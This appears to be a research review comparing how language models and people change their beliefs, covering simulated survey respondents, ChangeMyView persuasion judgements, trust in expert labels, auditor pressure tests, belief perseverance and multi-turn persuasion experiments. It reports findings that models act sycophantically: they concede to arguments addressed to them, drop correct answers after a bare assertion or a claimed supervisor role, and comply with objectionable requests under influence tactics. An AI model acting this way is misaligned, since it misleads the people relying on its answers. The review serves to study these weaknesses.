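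A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between people. So a model that has to make up a person's starting stance will mostly be wrong about that person, unless the profile includes something close to the question. Asking the participant directly avoids this problem and adds only one survey item.

In the survey comparison, belief in a false claim and willingness to share it were also more strongly correlated among simulated respondents than among real ones. The correlation was 0.34 to 0.61 among real respondents, depending on the survey, and 0.75 to 0.96 among simulated ones. People sometimes share things they doubt, for fun or to signal whose side they are on, and sometimes keep quiet about things they believe. A researcher who simulated a campaign to persuade people out of a false belief would probably see sharing fall along with the belief, and might expect the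 same of real people.

The simulated answers also followed the profiles too closely. In the US health survey, a statistical model using all the profile information explained 7% of the variation in people's beliefs but 83% in the simulated ones. The simulated beliefs depended mostly on attitudes. Removing the information about discussion partners clearly weakened predictions of the real answers but made almost no difference for the simulated ones.

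Some of this neatness comes from averaging. Each human answer is one person's and includes noise, but the researchers averaged the simulated answers over the 13 configurations before analysing them, which removes noise. If each configuration gave the same signal plus independent noise, averaging would raise the share of variation explained by the profile from about 27% for a single configuration to 83%. Even 27% is about four times the human figure. But the same calculation for beliefs in the South Korean survey gives about 18%, below the human figure of 23%. These calculations are an extreme case, because the configurations are unlikely to be fully independent. The exaggeration on health and climate is probably real but smaller than reported, and the Korean belief figures leave it in doubt.

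### Seeing what other people think

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports the stronger conformity. Its human data come from a live online experiment run around the 2024 US presidential election and described in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025). Groups of 10 to 28 people rated a political statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) and gave a reason. Each person then saw three other responses with their reasons, could change the rating, and chose whom to follow in later rounds. Two-thirds of the statements were false.

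The 2026 study covers 341 of these participants, who each discussed immigration or oil and fuel for three rounds, making 1,023 rounds in total. Twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families simulated every round. The models received the participant's demographics and personality scores but not the participant's first rating. Each model gave its own first rating of the statement, saw the same responses from others that the participant had seen, and then rated the statement again. It had access to earlier steps of the same round but not to previous rounds.

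The models' first ratings often differed from the participants', as the evidence above suggests they would. Participants' first ratings averaged about 2.25, compared with 1.45 for models that reason at length before answering and 2.55 for the others. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and the participants' was 0.31. Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising false statements. If so, they were simulating someone better informed than the participant.

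To measure conformity, the researchers calculated

$$\rho_{\text{social}} = \text{Spearman}\left(\bar{p}_i - b_i,\; b'_i - b_i\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the first rating, $b'_i$ the second and $\bar{p}_i$ the average rating among the peers on display. Spearman's correlation compares the rank orders of the two quantities. It is high if those who are furthest below their peers move up the most and those furthest above move down the most. For people it was about 0.32. For 11 of the 12 models it was higher, between 0.34 and 0.55, and in eight cases the difference was statistically significant. The exception was a small Qwen model at −0.02, which apparently took no account of its peers.

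These significance tests treat all 1,023 rounds as independent, though each person contributed three. Even under the strictest correction, which counts only 341 independent observations, six of the eight differences would remain significant, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Proma and colleagues conclude that the models conform more than people do.

The people the models chose to follow had similar average ratings to the people the participants chose. On average, seven of the nine models that could complete this step chose people whose ratings were further from the model's own first rating than the participants' choices were from theirs. Proma and colleagues interpret this as a weaker preference for like-minded people. But each model made up its own first rating, so it could follow exactly the same people as the participant and still appear to choose more distant ones.

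### Why small steps can look like strong conformity

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Spearman's correlation depends little on how far anyone moves. In a simple example, half the participants have peers one point above them, half have peers one point below, and everyone who moves does so towards the peers by the same number of points. The correlation then equals the square root of the share who move, whatever the size of the step. It is 0.32 if 10% of people each move two points, and 0.50 if 25% of simulated people each move one point. These shares are invented, but the correlations are close to the real ones. A simulator that makes many small changes will therefore score as more conformist than people who make a few large ones.

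That can't be the whole explanation. The models' average change was also larger than people's in the peer experiment, but only slightly larger in the Reddit study. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and Qwen3 showed no significant bias with the Reddit comments but significantly more conformity with the peers. The choice of models therefore doesn't explain the difference by itself, which leaves the design of the two experiments as the remaining explanation.

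The starting stance is an obvious possible explanation. The models in the Reddit study began with the real participant's stance. In the peer experiment, they began with their own guess, so they could be much further from their peers than the person had been and have more reason to move. For example, a model that had confidently rejected a statement would face three people who mostly accepted it. This helps explain the results of the reasoning models, whose first ratings were on average well below people's. It explains less about the other models, several of which had less varied first ratings than the participants and still scored around 0.5.

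Another problem with the formula is that the first rating is subtracted on both sides, so any random error in it raises the correlation. If someone accidentally rates a statement too high, the gap to the peers shifts downwards, and the second rating will probably come back down whether or not the peers had any influence. This happens with people too, but the models answered at a temperature of 1.2, which makes their output more random. Reminding the model of its first rating should limit the effect. Having the models rate the statements twice without showing them any peers would measure it.

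The material differed as well. Reddit comments contain arguments but no ratings, so a model has to judge how far each one should move the participant. The peer experiment showed the models a list of numbers on the same scale they had to use, and a model can easily move towards the average of a list. The prompt may have added to this by requesting a short rationale "explaining your update", which presumes that there was one, whereas people in the original experiment could leave their rating unchanged.

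Models do not conform strongly in every setting. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests models that answer as themselves on tasks with right answers, and compares them with the psychologist Solomon Asch's participants, who went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer about 32% of the time. The six models that reliably solved the tasks conformed in only 10.4% of cases. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Rating political statements on behalf of a stranger is among the harder tasks, since the model has little basis for confidence in what that person thinks. It would make sense for the model to rely on the peers, whereas the person knew their own opinion.

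In another study, simulated people clearly changed their minds less than real ones. Peng and colleagues asked 1,001 Americans and their digital twins to rate universal basic income from 0 to 100, write an argument for the other side that they found compelling, and rate it again. People moved 6.17 points towards the other side, and the twins moved 2.80. The researchers had expected the twins to move more, because developers train language models to be obliging. Only the instructions to people named the side to argue for, which may partly explain why the twins moved less.

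The spread of the changes again differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 14.80 points among people and 2.43 among the twins. So most twins probably shifted by a few points in the same direction, while people varied from no change to very large ones. The twins' effect was less than half the human effect in points, but nearly three times as large in standard deviations of the change.

People with more extreme opinions changed them slightly less, as one would expect if they were more certain, but twins with more extreme opinions changed them slightly more. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may lack anything like a person's sense of certainty. They also note that regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because extreme first answers tend to move towards the middle when the question is asked again.

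## Which arguments and tactics work on people and on models

In the Reddit study by Pohl and colleagues, models ranked comments almost independently of the people they were simulating, but that study used only 27 comments on three topics. With thousands of arguments, researchers can compare which kinds work on people and which work on models. Even if a tactic works on both, its effect may be much larger on one of them, and the tactics that work best on models may not work best on people.

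### Replies that changed someone's mind

The largest direct comparison also uses ChangeMyView, the forum those comments came from. If a reply changes the view of the person who started the discussion (the poster), the poster answers it with a Δ (delta) and explains why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected about 20,600 of these discussions. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, drew 3,016 pairs of replies from that collection. Both replies in a pair respond directly to the same post, but the poster gave a delta to only one.

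Eight models read each reply separately. The prompt told the model that it had written the post, showed it the reply and asked whether the reply had changed its view. A substantial adjustment counted as a change, so the model did not have to abandon the opinion altogether.

Kappa between the models' answers and the posters' deltas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had won a delta, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model says yes, and the formula for kappa reduces to

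$$\kappa = 2p_o - 1$$

GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters on 58.9% of replies (kappa = 0.178), and GPT-4o-mini agreed on about 54%. Random guessing would give 50%.

All eight models had similar error rates, between 41.1% and 46.1%, but they made different kinds of errors. The table shows three of the models, with percentages calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

| | Accepted, among replies that won a delta | Accepted, among replies that did not | Kappa |
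|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues call GLM-4.7 resistant because it mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, and Gemini receptive because it mostly erred by accepting replies that had not. Three of the eight models were resistant, four were receptive, and MiniMax was in between. In a balanced sample, kappa equals the gap between the table's first two columns, about ten points for all three models shown. These models were therefore about equally good at distinguishing replies that had worked from those that had not, though they differed greatly in how readily they accepted replies.

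The labels also depend on a sample in which half the replies won, whereas few do on the real forum. Tan and colleagues found that posters gave no delta in about 70% of active discussions and an average of 1.5 in the rest, which is less than half a delta per discussion overall. GLM-4.7, the most resistant model, accepted 27% of the losing replies. At that rate, it would change its mind nearly three times in a discussion with ten losing replies. Posters may not read every reply, while the models had to consider each one, but even the "resistant" models probably change their minds too often by the forum's standards.

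The models agreed with one another more than with the posters (kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55), which suggests that they share standards for a convincing reply that differ from people's.

### How well people do at the same task

The study had no people do the models' task, so it is unclear whether 59% is a poor score by human standards. The poster's delta records one person's reaction, and another person reading the same exchange might not predict it well either.

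Hidey and McKeown (2018) come close to providing the missing baseline in *Persuasive Influence Detection*. They showed paid online workers 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, each with one successful and one unsuccessful argument, and asked whether the poster would find each argument convincing. The majority vote was right 57.14% of the time, a kappa of about 0.14. When the workers had to pick the better of the two arguments, they were right 54.84% of the time, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing with so few discussions.

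People and models therefore seem to do about equally badly. All eight models fall within the margin of error around the workers' 57%, roughly five points either way. The comparison is not exact, because the workers saw everything the challenger had written in the discussion, while the models saw only the opening reply. The workers also had to predict the poster's reaction rather than play the poster.

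Still, a small neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of earlier discussions did better than 57%, scoring 63% on the discussions the workers had judged. Tan and colleagues found that always picking the longer of two opening replies identified the winner about 60% of the time. Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, so that figure slightly overstates how well the rule compares. But the best language model did only about as well as this length rule.

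The low kappas show that a model's verdict on a single argument is weak evidence of whether a particular person changed their mind, which is a problem for anyone who needs to simulate individuals accurately. They do not show that models are worse than people at judging persuasion.

### Whether a missing delta means nobody was persuaded

The delta is an imperfect label. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions, where the poster grants a good point without changing their mind. It argues that a yes-or-no signal from the poster alone almost certainly understates smaller shifts. A poster whose confidence falls from 90% to 75% may not think the change deserves a delta.

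Posters can also award a delta late or to the wrong reply. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) describes posters who read a comment, give it no delta, and return to award one after talking to others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their losing replies may have persuaded the poster later in the exchange. Anyone can award a delta, but Tan and colleagues counted only the poster's, so a reply that persuaded many other readers could still count as a failure.

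Timing also matters. In posts that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. A late reply may fail because the poster has already given way to someone else or has stopped reading. In their comparisons, Tan and colleagues required several unsuccessful arguments to come before the poster's last message, so that the poster was more likely to have seen them. Chen and colleagues paired each winning argument with a random losing one from the same discussion.

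A missing delta is therefore weak evidence that the poster was unmoved, and even weaker evidence about anyone else. But persuaded posters who gave no delta cannot explain most of the models' errors. If a fifth of the losing replies had in fact persuaded the poster, a judge who knew exactly who had been persuaded would disagree with the labels only on those replies, and would still score 90%. For that judge to score only 59%, about 82% of the losing replies would have to have persuaded the poster. Differences between people probably matter more, since an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another, and the models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post.

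### What people and models reward

Chen and colleagues also measured which features of a reply were associated with success. They fitted one regression to the posters' deltas and another to the pooled answers of all eight models. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often when the other features were equal.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
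| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models agree on the two strongest cues, length and links. They disagree most clearly about vocabulary. People were more often persuaded by replies that used different words from the post, while the models favoured replies that reused its words. Tan and colleagues had already found that different wording was the best single predictor of success on this forum. Chen and colleagues interpret the difference between people and models as a human taste for novelty. That is plausible, but the measure counts shared words, and a reply can use new words without containing a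 new idea.

The other differences between people and models are less certain. The study lists formatting among the things that sway models in particular, but the odds ratios for people and models are nearly identical. The human result just missed statistical significance, while the model result was based on eight times as many judgements. People responded to confident wording and models did not, as expected, but the gap is small and the study does not test it directly.

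Comparisons involving the original post are harder to defend. Chen and colleagues report that longer posts were harder to overturn, with odds ratios of 0.95 for people and 0.83 for models, and conclude that models are disproportionately resistant to changing their minds when the post is long. But each post appears once with a winning reply and once with a losing one, so no feature of the post can by itself be associated with the human outcome. The human odds ratio can only reflect how post length varies with features of the replies. The model odds ratio is meaningful, since a model could accept both replies to one post and reject both replies to another, but there is no comparable human figure.

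### Reason, emotion and credibility

Classical rhetoric divides appeals into logos (reasoning and evidence), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the speaker's credibility). Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, label the appeals in every reply. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other.

Purely emotional replies won a delta from people 41.7% of the time, but the models accepted only 24.3% of them on average. Emotion alone did slightly worse than average with people and much worse with models. The sample was built so that half the replies had won a delta, so the human figure does not mean that emotion persuades four people in ten. Only about 1% of replies, roughly 60, were purely emotional, so the human figure could easily be anywhere from 29% to 54%. The models' figure is below that range, so the difference is probably real, though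 its size is uncertain.

Appeals to credibility seem to persuade models more than people. Across more than 900 replies that combined appeals to credibility, reasoning and emotion, 57.1% succeeded with people and 65.9% with models. Some of the gap may come from models that are too easily persuaded by any argument. Replies that appealed to credibility alone succeeded around 30% of the time with both, but there were only about a dozen of them.

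### Playing the poster or watching from outside

The wording of the question changed the models' answers more than any feature of the arguments did. In a second version, the prompt described the model as an outside observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight models then rejected more replies, whether or not the replies had worked, and became resistant.

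Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most between the two prompts. As the poster, it accepted 84% of winning replies and 75% of losing ones. As an observer, it accepted 24% and 17%. The gap between winning and losing replies went from nine points to six, so the observer prompt made the model accept far fewer replies without making it better at telling good arguments from bad. It was wrong about 46% of the time with both prompts.

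Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy. In the first-person version, the challenger addresses the model directly, and a model trained to please may concede, while an observer has nobody to agree with. The prompts were otherwise nearly identical, which supports this reading. The drop was also larger for replies that contained reasoning (23.5 to 26 percentage points) than for the others (13.9 to 19.7 points), and a general reluctance to say yes would not obviously produce that difference.

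People show the opposite tendency. They think persuasive messages sway others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The comparison is loose because people in that research are describing their own minds, while the first-person model is describing a character. Still, simulated users may seem gullible if a developer asks them "has this changed your view?" and stubborn if the developer asks the same model "would this change the user's view?" The developer can't establish how persuadable real people are from either prompt alone.

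### Who is speaking

Models may weigh credibility heavily because a label such as "expert" affects them strongly. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested this by changing only the label. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Before answering, the model read that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer, which was right half the time.

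When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16% if they were other models. For moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as other models. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The models got 10 to 12% of reading questions wrong without any advice, so nine friends or nine other models had little effect on their answers to those questions.

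In a second experiment, the models were given opposite answers by a person and another language model. They rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the question set. They moved towards a friend in only 28 to 40% of cases, and usually moved towards the other language model instead.

Bajaj and Tiganj point out that people also give more weight to experts, so the effect has the same direction in models and people. They tested no people, however, so the study cannot show whether it is also the same size. Following nine unanimous experts is sensible, and it was harmful here only because of how the experiment was designed. The models also answered as themselves, so the study does not show whether a model would trust a friend more when playing a person who has friends.

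### Pressure on a model auditor

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, studied pressure that comes without an argument. The models played a senior associate at an audit firm, reviewing a fictional manufacturer that had set aside less money for bad debts and similar losses than the audit team expected. After each model made its own estimate, someone told it that the estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider, without giving a reason. The challenger was the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. In some versions the partner also mentioned a coming promotion, or the client mentioned a job opening. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, with 9,050 challenges in total.

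Auditing researchers have studied how these pressures affect people for decades. Wang concludes that the models showed the reverse of the classic human pattern for three of the four pressures.

| Pressure | Models | Classic account of people | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Estimates shifted in 9 of 12 settings | People yield | Classic studies pushed only towards leniency |
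| Colleague | Estimates shifted in 7 of 12 settings | Judgement does not change | People faced a group norm, models an explicit request |
| Client | Most models resisted a push towards the client's figure | People drift towards the client | Newer human studies are mixed |
| Career hint | Models yielded less | People yield more | An assumption behind the independence rules, with mixed recent evidence |

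"Three of four" overstates the evidence in the table. The peer comparison is between two different kinds of pressure, and the career comparison is between the models' behaviour and an assumption. The client result is the best evidence of a reversal. When the client's finance chief pushed for a lower estimate, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it at any setting, although Claude Haiku 5.5 did in about a third of trials. Wang had no human participants and proposes testing a human group on the same challenges next.

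Even in deferring to superiors, the models only partly resemble people. When the human auditors in the classic experiments gave way, they moved towards approving accounts they should have rejected. The GPT-6 models and Opus gave way to the partner almost only when the partner wanted a more cautious estimate, while Sonnet, Haiku and some open models gave way in both directions.

The career hints made the models more cautious. Compared with a filler sentence about a rescheduled meeting, a hint reduced movement towards the challenger by 5.8% of the distance between the client's figure and the audit team's, and raised the share of cases that the models referred to a superior by 41 percentage points. Both hints included praise, which may account for part of the reduced movement. But the models often described the client's job offer as a threat to their independence, as it is under the profession's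 code of ethics.

This may be a general hazard in simulating professionals. The training data presumably contain the rulebook, and a model asked to be an auditor can play the role as the rulebook describes it. A human auditor has also read the rulebook but has other motives, such as wanting a promotion. Wang did not test whether models playing customers are equally wary of anyone with a stake in the outcome. If they are, they would be harder to sell to than real customers and easier for a disinterested stranger to influence.

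### An effect, its size and its order

Many studies have now found that models respond to tactics that work on people. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as authority and commitment, also make models more compliant. They warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

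*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* gives a sense of how often the direction carries over.

That 2026 paper summarises large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on who receives the treatment or in what circumstances. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones.

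Effects on simulated users can also be much smaller than effects on people. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* reconstructs two experiments that told people how many of their compatriots care about climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, playing the participants, changed its beliefs about what others think by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for people. Sonnet still passed three equivalence tests on what participants intended to do, but the human effects on intentions were so small that a simulator that didn't react would also have passed.

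The same paper reanalyses GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from American survey experiments. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, so the model was good at telling strong treatments from weak ones, but it was poor at predicting the size of the effects. Its raw predictions reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with predicting no effect every time. Multiplying them by a scaling factor estimated from the other experiments raised the reduction to 66%.

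That result favours using simulated users to rank tactics and human data to set the size of the effects. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparison with human data can show by how much. Ranking also gets harder as the options become more alike. GPT-4 compared treatments from many different experiments, whereas each Reddit ranking covered only three comments on one topic.

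The same four styles of argument were the most convincing to Llama 2 and to human judges, but in a different order, in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023). One copy of the model argued with another that was playing a climate sceptic, using a different style each time. Arguments that expressed trust or emotional support convinced the sceptic more than half the time, followed by those that conveyed respect, at about 40%, and then factual knowledge. Human judges, choosing the more convincing of two arguments, strongly preferred knowledge. However, the judges saw only arguments that had already convinced the model, and they rated the arguments without reporting any change in their own beliefs. Llama 2 is also an old model.

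## Repeated pressure and belief perseverance

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a single argument or a single set of comments, so they didn't test what happens when a persuader keeps going, as persuaders usually do. In other studies that put models under repeated pressure, many gave up correct answers after a message or two. People are known for the opposite fault, belief perseverance, which means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Simulated users may therefore change their minds far too easily, but the tests of models differ from the experiments on people in ways that make a direct comparison misleading.

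### What people keep when the evidence is gone

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with 204 female students. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers had assigned these results at random in advance, and afterwards they explained this thoroughly. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but the false results still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the feedback and overheard the explanation also kept their impressions of the participants.

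Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested a belief about the world instead. They gave Stanford undergraduates two short case files, one on a successful firefighter and one on an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risky and cautious choices. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the participants and the cautious one for the other half. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers next explained in a written debriefing that the cases were fictitious, that other participants had received the opposite pattern, and that they did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. Participants then gave their personal beliefs anonymously.

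One question asked participants what percentage of risky choices they would expect from successful firefighters and from unsuccessful ones. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives a score from 100 (success goes with risk-taking) to −100 (success goes with caution). The table shows the average scores in the second experiment, which had ten people in each group.

| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
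|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Debriefed after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Debriefed, no explanation written | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Because the two groups read opposite case files, researchers can measure perseverance without knowing the truth about firefighters. Once participants know that both sets are invented, the groups should give the same answers on average, so any remaining gap comes from the discredited evidence. About half the gap remained after the debriefing, and about two-thirds remained if participants had written an explanation before it. The effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant on this question alone, but it was significant across all three measures combined.

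Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation, once someone has thought of it, no longer depends on the data that prompted it. Participants imagined a brave firefighter running into a burning building, or a reckless one endangering everybody, and the image remained plausible after the case files were discredited. The researchers add that keeping such a belief need not always be irrational, because a false example can remind someone of a sound reason. But the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong.

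Debriefed participants did hold significantly weaker beliefs in the second experiment, though. Anderson and colleagues describe the debriefing's impact in the first experiment as minimal, but that experiment had only ten undebriefed people per group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. A simulated user that ignored a debriefing would therefore be unrealistic too. The samples were also small and made up of students, few of whom cared about the subject.

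Researchers could easily run this experiment on simulated users by giving them the case files, asking for an explanation, withdrawing the evidence and measuring the remaining gap. The stress tests described next instead start with an answer that the model gets right and add false arguments, without withdrawing anything. A simulated user could resist false arguments and still drop a belief as soon as someone said that the evidence was invented, or do the reverse.

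### Four messages against a correct answer

Multi-turn tests of this kind go back to 2023, when Rongwu Xu and colleagues tried to talk models into believing misinformation, such as that the Earth is flat. Huang, Kwak and An reimplemented and extended that procedure in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026). They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. When a model answered correctly, they sent it up to four messages in favour of the wrong answer. The baseline messages repeated the wrong answer or appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. Other versions added a tactic, such as politeness, invented statistics or a claim to be the model's supervisor.

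After each message, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt and recorded yes or no. The conversation history included neither this check nor the model's replies to the persuader. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct through all four messages in the baseline version. The last column comes from a separate count and shows the share of all changed answers that changed after the first message.

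| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful posts | Changes that came after the first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 82.5% |

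The 82.5% figure for the smallest model is the share of its changes to initially correct answers that came after the first message, not the share of all its correct answers that it abandoned at that point. The model started with 2,704 correct answers and changed 2,473 of them, 2,039 after the first message. It therefore abandoned about 75% of its correct answers after one message and 91% after four. These counts come from an analysis of the models' stated confidence, so they presumably cover only the runs in which Huang and colleagues also asked for confidence scores.

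In the baseline version, the first message only asserted that the wrong answer was right, without giving reasons. Llama 3.2-3B mostly gave way after this message, which looks more like sycophancy than persuasion. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, changed 7% of its answers after the first message and 18% of the remaining ones after the second, which was the first to give reasons. Across all six models, 91% of the changes came after the first or second message.

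GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage because Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer, had answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o-mini was probably confident about many of the same questions, while the other models may have been guessing at some of them. The smaller Qwen model was firmer than the larger one, keeping 49% of its answers on average compared with 33%. This differs from earlier research, which *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sums up as showing that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

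Adding tactics had inconsistent effects. Claiming to be a supervisor raised the share of general-fact answers that Mistral 7B kept from 8.9% to 27.4%, and polite wording raised Llama 3.2-3B's share from 4.3% to 23.5%. Telling the model that it had low self-esteem lowered GPT-4o-mini's average by 19 points but hardly affected Qwen 2.5-7B. This result matters most for simulated users, because personas also assign traits through instructions. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people with moderate self-esteem were easier to persuade than those with low or high self-esteem. They did not intend their prompt to model a human trait, and a developer who wrote "low self-esteem" into a persona might get a more compliant user for reasons that have little to do with how self-esteem affects people.

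### Asking how sure the model is

Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models by asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with every answer. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic, the models instead kept fewer correct answers. Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 61.1% to 4.9% on hateful posts. But Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general facts and 23 on medical research, and Llama 3.2-3B also became somewhat firmer, so the paper's summary that asking for confidence increases vulnerability is true of only some of the models.

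The request also changes the task, because the model has to produce a score as well as an answer. Huang and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. Others are that the request brings out hidden doubts, or that the score has little to do with what keeps an answer stable.

The scores give some support to the last of these. In four models, the answers that survived all the messages had started with higher confidence than those that changed after the first message. In the other two, they had started with lower confidence. Llama 3.2-3B, one of these two, gave an average confidence of 4.36 to answers it abandoned after one message and 3.96 to those it never abandoned. People usually resist changing their minds more when they are more certain. Peng and colleagues suspected that their digital twins lacked a human-like sense of certainty, and these results suggest that asking a simulated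 user how sure it is will not reliably supply one.

### Opinions that rise and then fall back

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, let one model argue with another for up to four messages. The persuadee rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 at every turn and again at the end, when a separate prompt asked for its final decision. There were 961 debatable claims, for example about selling lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. To compare persuadees that started at different points, the researchers divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

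$$\text{NCA} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0} & \text{if } s_t \ge s_0 \text{ and } s_0 < 5 \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_t - s_0}{s_0 - 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_0$ is the first rating, $s_t$ is the final one, and NCA stands for normalised change in agreement. A persuadee that moves from 4 to 5 gets an NCA of 1, the same as one that moves from 1 to 5. A model that starts out mildly agreeing with most claims can therefore look extremely persuadable after moving one point on each.

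Most persuaders had the greatest influence with their first two messages, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. How the models ranked in resistance depended on the setting. On debatable claims, GPT-4o was among the hardest to persuade with a single message, but easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini over several messages. On false factual claims, both GPT models were at least 50% more resistant than any other persuadee.

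With misinformation, average agreement dropped again when the final prompt asked for a decision. Bozdag and colleagues found that the persuadee had sometimes drawn the persuader towards its own position. The persuadee then reported high agreement with what the persuader was now saying, and its rating fell when the final prompt restated the original claim. In other cases the persuadee seems to have gone along with the persuader during the conversation and returned to its own view afterwards. Either pattern would mislead anyone who read the ratings as a record of belief. The first is a measurement error, but the second resembles compliance in people.

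To check the ratings, the researchers had human annotators read 125 of the conversations and judge the persuadee's stance from its messages. The annotators agreed with the model's own rating on whether it was for, against or neutral 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. The persuadees also answered multiple-choice questions, and in most settings their choices matched their final ratings more than 90% of the time. The ratings therefore usually fit the persuadees' messages and answers, but these checks cannot show that the same messages would have persuaded a person, because no person was in the persuadee's position.

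The study also had no control group of persuadees that had an unrelated conversation. When the researchers asked for the same ratings repeatedly, without any persuasion, Llama 3.1-8B's starting rating matched its most frequent answer only 16% of the time, compared with 57% to 75% for the other four models. A persuadee that starts below its usual rating will probably drift back up, and the formula counts that as persuasion.

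### Models that hold on

Some models are hard to persuade, and prompting or training can make them much harder to persuade. When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers even against persuasive arguments, the share it kept rose from about 60% to at least 90%. After further training on 400 examples in which it had been talked out of a correct answer, the share was 98.6%. The same training hardly helped the Llama models. The researchers did not test whether the trained models would still accept a valid correction, and a model that has learned to distrust every argument might not.

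An assistant should keep a correct answer, but a simulated user playing someone open to persuasion errs as much by refusing to change its mind as by giving way at once. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin et al., 2025) tests models for both gullibility towards misinformation and stubbornness towards valid corrections, using questions of knowledge and safety. Even GPT-4o still gave the correct answer in only 27% of cases after sustained misleading persuasion.

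How easily a model changes its mind also depends on how clear the right choice is. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1-8B changed their decision in almost half of the scenarios where the right choice was debatable. When the right choice was clear, persuasion had almost no effect. People probably behave similarly, but the study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models find the same scenarios debatable as people do.

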